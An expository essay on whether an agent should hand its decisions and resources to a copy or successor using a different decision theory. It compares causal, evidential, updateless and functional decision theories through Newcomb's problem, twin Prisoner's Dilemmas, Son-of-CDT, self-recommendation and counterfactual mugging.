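# Handing decisions to a copy or successor that uses a different decision theory

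## The decision theories and the argument for handing over

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. Rival theories agree about most choices, but they disagree when something the agent can't influence, such as another party's forecast of its choice, is correlated with what it chooses. In such cases, an agent's decision rule can cause it to do badly by its own standards. An agent that foresees this can build another agent that wants the same things but uses a different decision rule, and give that agent its resources.

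The parent is the agent that has this option. A successor is any agent that the parent builds, or turns itself into, to act in its place. A copy is an agent made from the parent, with the parent's goals and memories but possibly a different decision theory. The handover is the moment when control of resources passes to the copy or successor. The option is mostly fanciful for humans but less so for software. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that other agents can duplicate or inspect an AI system's source code.

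### Expected utility, and two ways to say "if"

The theories at issue share a common core. An agent assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how much it wants that outcome, and picks the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and P(o if a) is the probability of o on the supposition that the agent performs a. Decision theories disagree about what "if" means here. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, illustrate the disagreement with an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If you learn that she took the $1, she presumably had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 in the situation as it actually is, she would be $99 poorer than if she had taken the $100.

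Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the "if" of learning. The agent chooses the act a that maximises

E[U | a, x]

where E stands for expected value and x for everything the agent has observed. It holds fixed only its present evidence, and lets its estimate of anything else shift with the news that it has performed a.

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the "if" of intervening. The agent maximises

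E[U | do(a), x]

where "do" means reaching into the agent's model of the world, setting the act by hand, and letting the change spread only to the act's effects. Everything that the act does not cause stays fixed, however strongly it correlates with the act.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case in which the two theories disagree. A transparent box, A, holds $1,000. An opaque box, B, holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B.

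An evidential decision theorist takes only B. Given that she one-boxes, B is full with probability 0.99, so she expects $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, she expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, which is $11,000.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Let p be her probability that B is full. Nothing she does now can alter p, so one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. The predictor can follow this reasoning too and leaves B empty, so the causal decision theorist typically gets $1,000.

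Causal decision theorists reply, in an argument Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to James Joyce, that the predictor rewards irrationality and that a rational agent is not at fault for missing out on the reward. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays agents for predictably taking one box, however they arrive at that choice. This dispute has limited bearing on the question of handing over. A causal decision theorist can grant that one-boxers end up richer and still insist that two-boxing is the rational choice. Whether she should want a one-boxer to manage her money is a separate question, which she can use her own theory to answer.

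Problems of this kind, in which something outside the agent's causal influence correlates with its choice, are called Newcomb-like.

### The twin Prisoner's Dilemma

The argument also works without a predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) uses a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which two identical deterministic agents each cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each agent cares only about its own payoff and knows that the other is identical.

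The causal decision theorist again starts from a fixed probability p, this time that her twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. So she defects, her twin does the same, and each gets 1. The evidential decision theorist treats her choice as conclusive evidence of her twin's. She compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

The evidential decision theorist can still cooperate when the other player is not an exact copy. If the other player matches her act 90% of the time, her expected values are 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting, so she cooperates. The causal decision theorist still defects, because her calculation does not include the correlation.

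### Updateless and logical decision theories

So far, EDT agents seem to end up richer than CDT agents. But both evaluate acts after taking account of everything they have observed, which costs them money.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts a million dollars in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing B full. An evidential decision theorist who sees the million in this version takes both boxes, because she already knows what B contains and her choice gives her no new evidence about it. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves B empty. MacDermott and colleagues put the expected winnings of an evidential or a causal agent at about $11,000, and those of an agent bound in advance to take only B on seeing the million at $990,010. Both the evidential and the causal agent would therefore accept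 such a binding commitment if offered it beforehand.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the proposal to act as one would have wanted to commit oneself to act before learning one's present observations, whether or not one ever had the chance. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, set it out for a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return some output Y. The program considers what would follow, throughout the world, from its returning Y on that input. It chooses the Y that maximises

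Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

where E is a complete history of the world (for Dai, the joint execution history of all the programs the agent cares about) and P_Y(E) is the probability of that history if S returns Y on input X. The agent never throws away the histories that its observations rule out. What it holds fixed is its initial beliefs, together with whatever does not depend on what S returns.

In Dai's example, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. For an evidential or causal agent, paying now would only lose $100. An updateless agent still gives weight to the possibility of tails, where being disposed to pay earns it $10,000. If the predictor is reliable, that disposition is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000, less half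 of $100), so the updateless agent pays.

Soares and Fallenstein find two separable ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, instead of choosing a single act. (Dai's 2009 formula still picks one output for one input.) The second is to treat the choice as determining what an algorithm outputs, and therefore what every instance of that algorithm outputs. Choosing policies is enough to solve the transparent boxes problem but not the twin problem, because a causal decision theorist who chooses policies still thinks she can't affect her twin's policy, and so she defects.

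Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory (FDT) around the idea of a shared algorithm. They compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither calculator affects the other, but both must give the same answer to the same sum. An FDT agent intervenes as a causal decision theorist does, but on the output of its decision function rather than on its bodily movement. Everything that depends on that output then changes with it, including the predictor's forecast and the twin's choice.

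FDT differs from EDT, as the smoking lesion problem shows. In this problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that the agent will get cancer. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not contain a model of anyone's reasoning, so the correlation gives the agent no reason to abstain.

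Logical decision theory (LDT) is the name for the whole family, UDT and FDT included, in which a choice settles the output of every instance of the same decision procedure. The members are close relatives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their preferred version of FDT also selects policies. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but judge that the dependence he had in mind coincides with FDT's. In their notation the updateless form of the theory maximises

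E[U | do(π)]

where π is the agent's policy and "do" now spreads along logical as well as physical dependence.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, million visible | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT choosing policies | one box | one box | defect |
| UDT, FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

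FDT, in the bottom row, has the best record but is the least finished of the theories. Nobody has a general method for working out which facts depend logically on a decision procedure's output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

### Changing oneself and building a successor

An agent that would prefer to choose by another rule might rewrite its own code, or it might write a new program, load it onto the same hardware with the same memories, and switch itself off. These are the same decision, because either way the same program then acts with the same resources. Any theory that values acts by their outcomes therefore gives the two equal value.

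Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, build the point into a formal model in which each action determines both what the agent does to its environment and which policy it will follow at the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged chooses its current policy again, so every agent is always choosing a successor, usually one much like itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, reach a similar view by a different argument. An agent that is physically part of the world it reasons about has no special access to its future self, which is one more part of the environment. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), delegation and self-modification also raise the same worry about trust, since an agent that delegates to a second agent and a machine that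 edits its own code both need assurance that the later reasoner will reason correctly.

The equivalence fails for a parent that values its survival as an end in itself, if it counts switching off as death but rewriting as growth. It also fails if one route takes more resources, or if onlookers respond differently to the two.

A decision theory is self-recommending if an agent who follows it would choose to keep it when free to choose any theory from then on. CDT is not self-recommending in general, and the successor that a causal decision theorist would build is nicknamed Son-of-CDT.

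When a successor replaces its parent, one agent remains, and one rule governs everything it owns. When a copy runs beside its parent, there are two agents, and the parent's old rule still governs whatever the parent kept. The parent can watch the copy, trade with it and perhaps take resources back, but the two can also end up playing against each other. If the parent changes its own rule before making the copy, the copy inherits the change, but a later change causally affects only the parent.

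Whether a parent and its copy can end up in a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on what "the same goals" means. The twins above have the same goals only in the sense that each wants a high payoff for itself. If both instead wanted a high total payoff, cooperating would raise the total by 1 whatever the other did (from 3 to 4, or from 2 to 3), so even two causal decision theorists would cooperate. A parent whose goals concern the state of the world therefore has less to fear from its copy than a parent whose goals refer to itself. Both kinds of parent may still face Newcomb-like problems with outsiders.

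### The argument

The case for handing over can now be put as four premises and a conclusion.

1. Another decision theory would achieve more by the parent's own goals than the theory the parent now uses.
2. The gain survives other agents' knowing who built the copy.
3. The copy keeps the parent's goals.
4. The parent has good reason to believe all of this.

Therefore the parent should hand over most of its resources to a copy that uses the other theory.

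"Achieve more" means get more expected utility, and the theories disagree about how to calculate that. When the parent decides, it can use only its own theory. A causal decision theorist can therefore count only the gains that building the copy would cause, while an evidential decision theorist may also count gains that building it would be evidence of.

The argument includes a premise about other agents because the problems that make a change of theory attractive involve parties who predict, inspect and bargain. Such a party may know the parent's original code, and may treat the copy as something the parent made to get a better deal.

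To keep the parent's goals, the copy must start with them and still pursue them after the handover, because by then it controls the resources and may build successors of its own. Researchers call it "tiling" when an agent's properties persist through a line of successors because no agent in the line wants to change them.

The argument needs the premise about belief because a copy might be loyal, effective and safe from exploitation, as the other three premises require, while the parent has no way to tell. In that case the parent could not responsibly hand over its decisions. The parent must also make this judgment before the handover, and an agent worth handing over to may well make choices that the parent could not have predicted.

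## Which successor a causal decision theorist would build

A causal decision theorist can see a reason to hand her decisions to a successor while still endorsing two-boxing. Building an agent has effects, some of them very large, and she can rank the possible successors by the effects of building each one. The successor she chooses acts quite unlike her in some Newcomb-like problems and exactly like her in others, depending on when the problem began.

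Soares and Fallenstein considered this question to answer an objection to their own research, that programmers need not look for a good decision theory because a machine that can rewrite itself has every incentive to find one. They grant that a self-modifying causal agent would fix many of its failings, but their example shows the limits of those fixes.

### Before and after copying

The example adds a timetable to the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. At time 1 a causal agent can rewrite itself. At time 2 someone copies it. At time 3 each of the two agents can rewrite itself, and at time 4 they play.

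At time 1 the copy does not exist yet, so it will inherit any change the agent makes to itself. If the agent changes nothing, it and the copy will both defect, and the agent will get 1. If the agent rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate, and the agent will get 2. The rewrite causes the higher payoff, so CDT recommends it.

Now suppose the agent did not change its code at time 1. At time 3 the twin exists, and changes to the agent's own code will not affect it. As before, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, where p is the twin's probability of cooperating, so defecting is better whatever p is. The agent therefore rejects the change it would have accepted at time 1. The twin reasons the same way and rejects it too, so both defect and each gets 1.

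The rewrite at time 1 must change how the agent reasons, because a habit of cooperating would not last on its own. An agent that still reasoned causally would notice at time 3 that dropping the habit gains 1 whatever the twin does, and would drop it. The successor must therefore not want to change back. The example also requires the twins to be identical. If the program could tell whether it was running as the original or as the copy, a parent that cared only about its own payoff would write it to defect as the original and cooperate as the copy, and would get 3.

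Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* gives a larger version. Twenty players each choose whether to cooperate, which adds $2,000 to every other player's payoff, or defect, which adds $5,000 to their own. A perfect predictor called Omega tells the agent that the other nineteen players will be copies of the agent made overnight, and leaves it a book on committing oneself by self-hypnosis. If the agent doesn't use the book, all twenty players defect and each gets $5,000. If it hypnotises itself into cooperating before nightfall, all twenty cooperate and each gets $38,000. A causal agent that cares nothing for its copies will therefore hypnotise itself that day, though it would have no reason to do so once the copies had been made.

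### A successor with a cut-off date

The agent has the same preferences at time 1 and time 3. Soares and Fallenstein explain the reversal by a change in what they call the optimisation target, which is an agent's preferences together with its method of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent always distinguishes what it can still affect from what it can't. It can affect the twin's program at time 1 but no longer can by time 3, so its optimisation target shifts. At time 1 the agent foresees this shift and counts it as a loss, so it will pay to prevent it.

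The same reasoning gives a general result. Let t be the time of the handover. The parent chooses the successor's policy π, which covers everything the successor will ever do, including any rewriting of itself. A causal parent wants the policy that maximises

E_t[U | do(π)]

where E_t is the parent's expectation on its evidence at t, and "do(π)" means putting that policy into the successor. Whatever other agents do as a result of examining the successor counts as an effect of this act. Whatever was settled before t stays fixed.

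A successor that used ordinary CDT would, at some later time t′, maximise E_t′[U | do(a)], holding fixed everything settled before t′, including any forecasts that others had made by examining it between t and t′. When its payoff depends on those forecasts, it will depart from the policy the parent wanted, and the parent expects to lose as a result. So the parent builds a successor that always chooses by the causal calculation as it stood at t. Oesterheld's version of the rule is to do whatever one would have committed oneself at t to doing in the present situation. This single change covers every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, so the parent needn't foresee each one.

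A causal decision theorist would build a successor called Son-of-CDT. This agent acts as if it controls whatever correlates logically with its choices, so long as that thing is also a causal consequence of its creation. The entry *Son of CDT* in the online encyclopedia Arbital describes the moment of its creation as having "magical significance" to the agent.

A case that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how such an agent behaves. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers it a lift to town in return for a promise of $1,000 on arrival. The driver is selfish and very good at detecting lies. A causal agent would keep its money once in town, and the driver can tell, so the driver leaves it in the desert. Suppose instead that the stranded agent is a successor that a causal parent built before the trip, at time t. The successor pays in town, although it is already safe,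 because from the standpoint of t the policy of paying causes the rescue.

Son-of-CDT is therefore updateless about what it learns after t, but it still takes into account what its parent already knew. In Dai's coin example, a parent that has seen the coin land heads will not build a successor that hands over the $100. If the coin has landed but the parent doesn't yet know the result, it will build one that pays, provided the predictor will examine the successor. Son-of-CDT cooperates with a twin copied from it after t and defects against one that already existed, whereas a CDT agent that merely chooses policies defects against every twin.

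If Son-of-CDT builds further agents, it gives them the same cut-off date, t. A descendant with a later cut-off would ignore the correlations that formed between t and that later date. Son-of-CDT would count those correlations, because it judges everything, including its descendants, from the standpoint of t.

The following table applies the rule to Newcomb's problem with the 99% accurate predictor. The amounts are the average winnings an onlooker would expect.

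| What the predictor examined | Son-of-CDT | Plain LDT successor |
|---|---|---|
| The successor, after the handover | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 |
| The parent, before the handover | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,000 |
| A later descendant, after the handover | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 |
| The parent, before the handover, to forecast a later descendant | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,000 |

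In the second and fourth rows, the parent refuses to build a one-boxing successor even if it knows how skilled the predictor is. It can be nearly sure that the predictor foresaw the whole handover and left box B empty, but it still calculates that a one-boxing successor would forgo $1,000 for nothing. The same flaw leaves Son-of-CDT open to pressure from anyone who has the parent's original code.

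### Whether the parent would build a plain LDT agent

Given the right-hand column, some people doubt that a causal parent would use a cut-off at all. In a simple version of their argument, an agent wants only to increase the number of paperclips in the world and can turn money into paperclips. It expects to meet predictors, some of whom may have studied it already. It can keep control, hand over to Son-of-CDT, or hand over to a plain LDT agent that also wants paperclips. The LDT agent takes one box no matter when the prediction was made, so it gets more money and makes more paperclips. The parent can bring about that outcome only by choosing the LDT agent. Since CDT is the theory of bringing about the best outcome one can, it should recommend the LDT agent.

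Whether this works depends on when the predictor makes her decision. Suppose she examined the parent and filled the boxes before the handover, and the parent gives probability p to box B's being full. Keeping control and handing over to Son-of-CDT are then each worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, while handing over to the LDT agent is worth p × $1,000,000. Parents who build LDT agents do tend to find box B full because the predictor saw what they were going to build, but building one now has no causal effect on what is in the box.

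If the predictor instead waits for the handover and examines whichever agent will choose, a parent that keeps control can expect $11,000 and an LDT successor $990,000. But Son-of-CDT can also expect $990,000, because the prediction now comes after t. The argument for the LDT agent works only if the handover makes the predictor revise her forecast, and in that case the cut-off at t doesn't lower Son-of-CDT's expected payoff.

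As long as other parties respond only to what the successor would do, a plain LDT agent can never score higher than son-of-CDT on the parent's estimate, because son-of-CDT by definition follows the policy that scores highest on it. The LDT agent can tie, though, and a parent that expects no problems that originate before the handover could reasonably prefer it because it is simpler to write.

Uncertainty about when the prediction was made also makes the two successors act more alike. A successor facing the boxes may not know whether the predictor examined it or its parent. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more than two-boxing if the predictor examined the successor, and $1,000 less if she examined the parent. Son-of-CDT therefore takes one box, as an LDT agent would, whenever it gives a probability above about 0.1% to the prediction's having come after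 the handover. That threshold rises as the prize shrinks relative to the sure $1,000, so the two successors then differ in more cases.

The tie depends on other parties caring only about behaviour, and they may not. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a hypothetical being called Upsilon, who fills box B only for agents that choose an option because it comes first in the alphabet. A causal parent that expected to deal mainly with Upsilon would build an alphabetical chooser. If it expected to deal with people who trust LDT agents and distrust agents with unusual cut-off dates, it would build an LDT agent. CDT recommends whatever program the parent expects to have the best effects, regardless of which decision theory that program uses.

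### Whether a theory ought to recommend itself

A causal agent that expects to meet predictors will thus choose to stop using CDT if it can. Whether that counts against CDT is an old question. The philosopher Brian Skyrms observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a series of problems is itself a decision problem, to which one can apply that method.

Meacham (2010) made the test exact in *Binding and Its Consequences*. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every possible decision problem. A decision rule is self-recommending, relative to a given set of beliefs and desires, if the strategies its followers would carry out are among those the rule ranks highest.

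No rule passes the test from every standpoint, and none should have to. Someone who knows that a coin landed heads, and that she will forget this before she can bet, has reason to prefer a later self that always bets on heads. An alcoholic may rank going to the bar and not drinking above staying home, and still do well to stay home. Both might have good grounds for handing decisions to someone else, but because of a bad memory or a weak will rather than a faulty decision rule. Meacham therefore limits the test to agents who expect to update by conditionalisation (the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence), keep the same utilities, and almost certainly follow their rule.

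CDT fails even this restricted test, and it can fail without any predictor. In a case called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, at ever shorter intervals, finishing in two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the next 1/4, and so on, up to a total of 1. If she takes infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many of the others, so for each piece, she is better off taking it. She therefore takes them all and ends up at −9. CDT ranks the strategy of stopping after the first hundred pieces far above the strategy its followers carry out.

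Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blamed Eve's situation rather than her theory. If Eve could irrevocably bind herself to stop, CDT would recommend doing so. Meacham extracts from their discussion a Binding Principle: if a theory has a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. On his reading, binding is an extra act, unrelated to willpower, that takes the agent straight to the outcome her plan would have reached. Building a successor is such an act. If the principle is sound, CDT's failure to recommend itself is not a fault in a parent that can hand over its decisions, because that parent is following CDT when it does so.

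Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to an older defence that appealed to mixed acts, in which the agent leaves the choice to chance, and finds it problematic for similar reasons. He also shows that the principle does not answer the complaint that CDT's followers end up poor. If the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born, the agent cannot affect it by binding itself, so even a causal agent with every power to bind itself takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

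That case also shows that self-recommendation is little evidence that a policy is good. At any time after its birth, a causal agent will rank two-boxing above one-boxing in that problem, so it recommends itself there. Son-of-CDT judges everything from the standpoint of t, so it will always endorse its own policy, yet it averages $11,000 in the second row of the table. A parent that finds that its proposed successor recommends itself has learned only that the successor will not want to change, which matters for keeping a promise or a policy in force.

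### Wishing to be another type of agent

Functional decision theorists Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint, pointing out that an FDT agent needs no binding commitments because it can adopt the best disposition on the spot. Arbital's introduction describes how a causal agent, which lacks that ability, may pay to bind itself and then pay again to undo the binding. Before the predictor arrives, the agent pays $100 for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. If it later gets an unexpected chance, it pays another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left box B empty.

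Causal decision theorists can accept the story and deny that it shows any irrationality. Soares and Fallenstein credit Burgess (2004) with explaining why CDT tells agents to pay for the chance to commit themselves, which is that a commitment made early enough has good effects. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite him in a thought experiment where a causal agent receives two offers. One, made before the predictor makes her forecast, would bind the agent to take one box. The other, made before the cancer spreads, would bind it not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. The agent eagerly accepts the first offer and dismisses the second. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that predictors differ from lesions in a way that a decision theory should take into account. A causal decision theorist can reply that CDT already does so, because binding oneself early changes the forecast, while giving up smoking does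 not change the lesion.

James Joyce defends the choice itself in a dialogue that Arbital quotes. Rachel, a causal decision theorist, has taken the sure $1,000, while Irene, who refused it, has a million. When Irene asks whether she wishes she were the refusing type, Rachel admits that she does. But Joyce writes that Rachel is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". The psychologist had already predicted that Rachel would take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get.

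Arbital replies that Rachel dooms herself by assuming she can't control her type. Her decision procedure determines her type as it runs, and it could have chosen one-boxing in the same sense that anyone could act differently from how they do. Arbital borrows Gary Drescher's point that by raising your hand today, you settle a fact about the universe a billion years ago, namely that its state then would lead to your raising your hand. If control in this sense is enough, Rachel controls her type. Joyce would say it isn't enough, so the dispute depends on what "control" means, and the amount of money won can't settle that.

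Joyce's reply supports much of the case for handing decisions over. Rachel wishes she had Irene's options, so if she expects to face another psychologist next week, she has a causal reason to acquire those options by then. Her view therefore commits her to building a successor like Irene for problems that have not yet begun, but not for those where the psychologist has already made the forecast.

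The argument from wealth can also be used to defend CDT. In an example from Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it. A causal agent ignores the announcement, since it has no bearing on what her bet would cause. She bets on the Yankees each time and can expect to finish $7 up. An evidential agent who hears that she will win prefers winning $2 to winning $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she prefers losing $1 to losing $2. She therefore bets on the Red Sox each time and can expect to finish $7 down. So in some worlds a parent would do better to leave CDT in charge than to hand over to EDT. Whether a parent should expect another theory to achieve more always depends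 on the problems it expects to meet.

### Choices in sequence

Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) challenges the reasoning behind two-boxing on its own terms. The simplest argument for taking both boxes is that you should not choose an act if you know that a particular alternative would have left you better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for series of choices, which CDT violates in his Newcomb Insurance example.

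Box A is now empty, and box B holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only B. After choosing, but before seeing inside B, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. A bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

| Choice and bet | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
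| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the agent bets, it is almost certain that the predictor was right, so it bets "right". Knowing this in advance, a causal agent may take one box if it thinks the predictor expected that, and both if it thinks the predictor expected both. Either way, it then bets "right". But taking one box and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", whatever the prediction was, and taking both and betting "right" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". The agent therefore makes a series of choices that it knows is worse than another it can identify. Ahmed concludes that the original principle has lost its motivation.

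Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, answers that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later acts as it would treat someone else's. Nobody thinks a principle of this sort holds for groups, since two defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma would both have done better by cooperating, but neither could have brought that about alone. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, the agent takes one box, bets "right" and expects $125. The better row requires taking both boxes and making the opposite bet, and the agent is never able to choose that combination.

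This is a fair answer for an agent that can't bind itself. But a parent building a successor can settle both choices at once, so the timing of the prediction matters again. If the predictor will examine the successor, the parent installs "one box, bet right" and expects about $125, the same as Schwarz's agent would have got unaided. If the predictor has already made its prediction, that plan looks worse to the parent than "both boxes, bet wrong". Schwarz considers a variant in which the agent can also toss a coin that the predictor can't foresee. The only plan a causal agent can then settle on is to let the coin choose the boxes and to bet "wrong", which is worth $75 if the two predictions are equally likely. So a causal agent that can bind itself after the prediction, and does so exactly as its theory recommends, can expect $50 less than if it had made each choice as it came.

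### An agent that may be the predictor's simulation

So far the causal agent has assumed that it is facing real boxes. Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others have questioned this. To predict someone's choice reliably, a predictor may have to run a simulation detailed enough to have the same thoughts as that person. The agent then can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

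Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the calculation for an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated. By one-boxing, the agent gains $1,000,000 if it is simulated and loses $1,000 if it is real, an average gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. One-boxing is better on average if the probability of being simulated is above about one in a thousand. A causal agent that reasons this way takes one box without changing its decision theory, and it has nothing to gain from a successor in this problem.

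The reply can still work if the predictor is less accurate. Suppose she is right 75% of the time because she tosses a coin, filling box B at random on heads and running the simulation on tails. The question of how likely the agent is to be the simulated one has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how to divide one's belief between awakenings that feel the same. The two usual answers to that puzzle give probabilities of a quarter and a third. One-boxing comes out ahead by about $249,000 if the probability is a quarter and $333,000 if it is a third.

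To apply the same calculation to the twins, suppose that an agent wants one particular twin to do well and thinks it is equally likely to be either twin. Cooperating lowers the favoured twin's payoff by 1 if the agent is that twin and raises it by 2 if the agent is the other. The average gain is 0.5, whatever the probability p that the other player cooperates. A causal agent with these beliefs and this goal would therefore cooperate at time 3 as well as at time 1, and Soares and Fallenstein's reversal would not occur.

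Cooper and colleagues ask how far the method extends. They describe each other party by a dependence function, which gives the probabilities of that party's acts for each probability distribution over the agent's own acts. They prove that if these functions are differentiable, the agent can adopt beliefs about who it might be on which CDT permits the best policy. The best policy here is the one with the highest expected value before the problem begins, counting correlations as an evidential decision theorist would. But with these beliefs CDT also permits any other policy that no small shift towards another act would improve, so an agent could settle on a mediocre policy and see no reason to change it.

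The method can fail if dependence functions are allowed to be discontinuous. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which no reasonable set of beliefs makes CDT permit the best policy. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that could not arise under its policy.

The reply also depends on what the agent wants and whom it thinks it might be. Oesterheld notes that a simulated agent has a reason to one-box only if it cares about the money the real one receives. An agent that wants paperclips in the real world will care, but one that wants a high payoff for itself, whoever it turns out to be, may not. Twins who can tell themselves apart by the colour of their shoes will go back to defecting if each gives no probability to being someone with the other's shoes. The reply also has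 trouble with a predictor who works from the agent's genes, since she need not run any simulation. To handle that case, the agent would have to think it might be any process that is bound to match its choice. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent perhaps ought to think this, on the ground that what matters for being someone is how that someone functions. This is much easier to doubt than the idea that one might be a simulation.

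When the simulation reply holds, it changes what a causal parent builds as well as how it acts. In the second row of the table, the predictor studied the parent before the handover. Suppose she simulated the parent choosing a successor, then simulated that successor in front of the boxes. The real parent, choosing now, can't rule out that it is the simulated one. If it is, building a one-boxer fills the box. By the same calculation as before, a parent that assigns a probability above one in a thousand to being the simulation builds a successor that takes one box even against this early prediction. A parent that is certain it is real builds Son-of-CDT, with the cut-off at t, but an uncertain parent has much less reason to hand over. If it does hand over, it has reason to leave out the cut-off wherever the early prediction was a simulation of this kind.

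## Which successor an evidential or updateless agent would build

An evidential parent also has reason to hand over its decisions, but to a successor other than Son-of-CDT. Suppose the 99% accurate predictor examined the parent yesterday, forecast how many boxes its successor would take, and filled box B or left it empty. A causal parent still builds a two-boxer. An evidential parent treats its choice of successor as evidence about what the predictor did. If it builds a one-boxer, the predictor probably foresaw this and filled the box, so it expects $990,000. It expects only $11,000 if it builds a two-boxer, so it builds the one-boxer.

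The evidential parent would have taken one box itself, so it gains nothing here by handing over the decision. If the boxes are transparent, an evidential agent usually finds box B empty, so a parent that has not yet looked gains by building a successor that will take only box B even when it can see the million inside. Building that successor is good evidence that the million is there, even though the predictor acted yesterday. If the parent looks first and sees the million, it builds a successor that takes both boxes.

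In general, an evidential parent that hands over at time t wants the policy π that maximises

E_t[U | π]

where E_t is again the parent's expectation on its evidence at t, and conditioning on π means learning that it has given its successor that policy. The causal parent's formula has do(π) in place of π. A causal parent holds fixed everything settled before t, whether it knows about it or not, while an evidential parent holds fixed only what it knows at t. So Son-of-CDT's cut-off is a date, and the evidential successor's cut-off is a state of knowledge. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the evidential parent will build a cooperator even after the copying, because its twin will build one too.

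Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (2017) uses "updateless EDT" to mean the result of an EDT agent choosing a policy as soon as the agent comes into existence. An evidential parent that hands over its decisions at that moment builds an updateless successor. If the parent waits, its successor will judge everything from what the parent knew at the handover.

### Counterfactual mugging

Dai's coin example is a version of counterfactual mugging, which shows how much the timing of the handover matters. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a perfect predictor and smaller stakes. The predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100 if it would have paid on heads.

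Before the toss, a successor that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, and one that refuses has an expected value of $0, so both causal and evidential parents build the one that pays. Once the parent has seen the coin land heads, a successor that pays is worth −$10 and one that refuses is still worth $0, so both kinds of parent build the one that refuses.

Causal and evidential parents disagree when the coin has landed and the predictor has already made her forecast and paid out anything she owes, but the parent has seen none of this. To a causal parent, a successor that pays now costs $5 on average and brings in nothing. An evidential parent still values such a successor at $45, because building one is evidence that the predictor expected it.

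| When the parent builds its successor | Causal parent | Evidential parent | Updateless parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss and the forecast | payer | payer | payer |
| After both, with the coin unseen | refuser | payer | payer |
| After seeing heads | refuser | refuser | payer |

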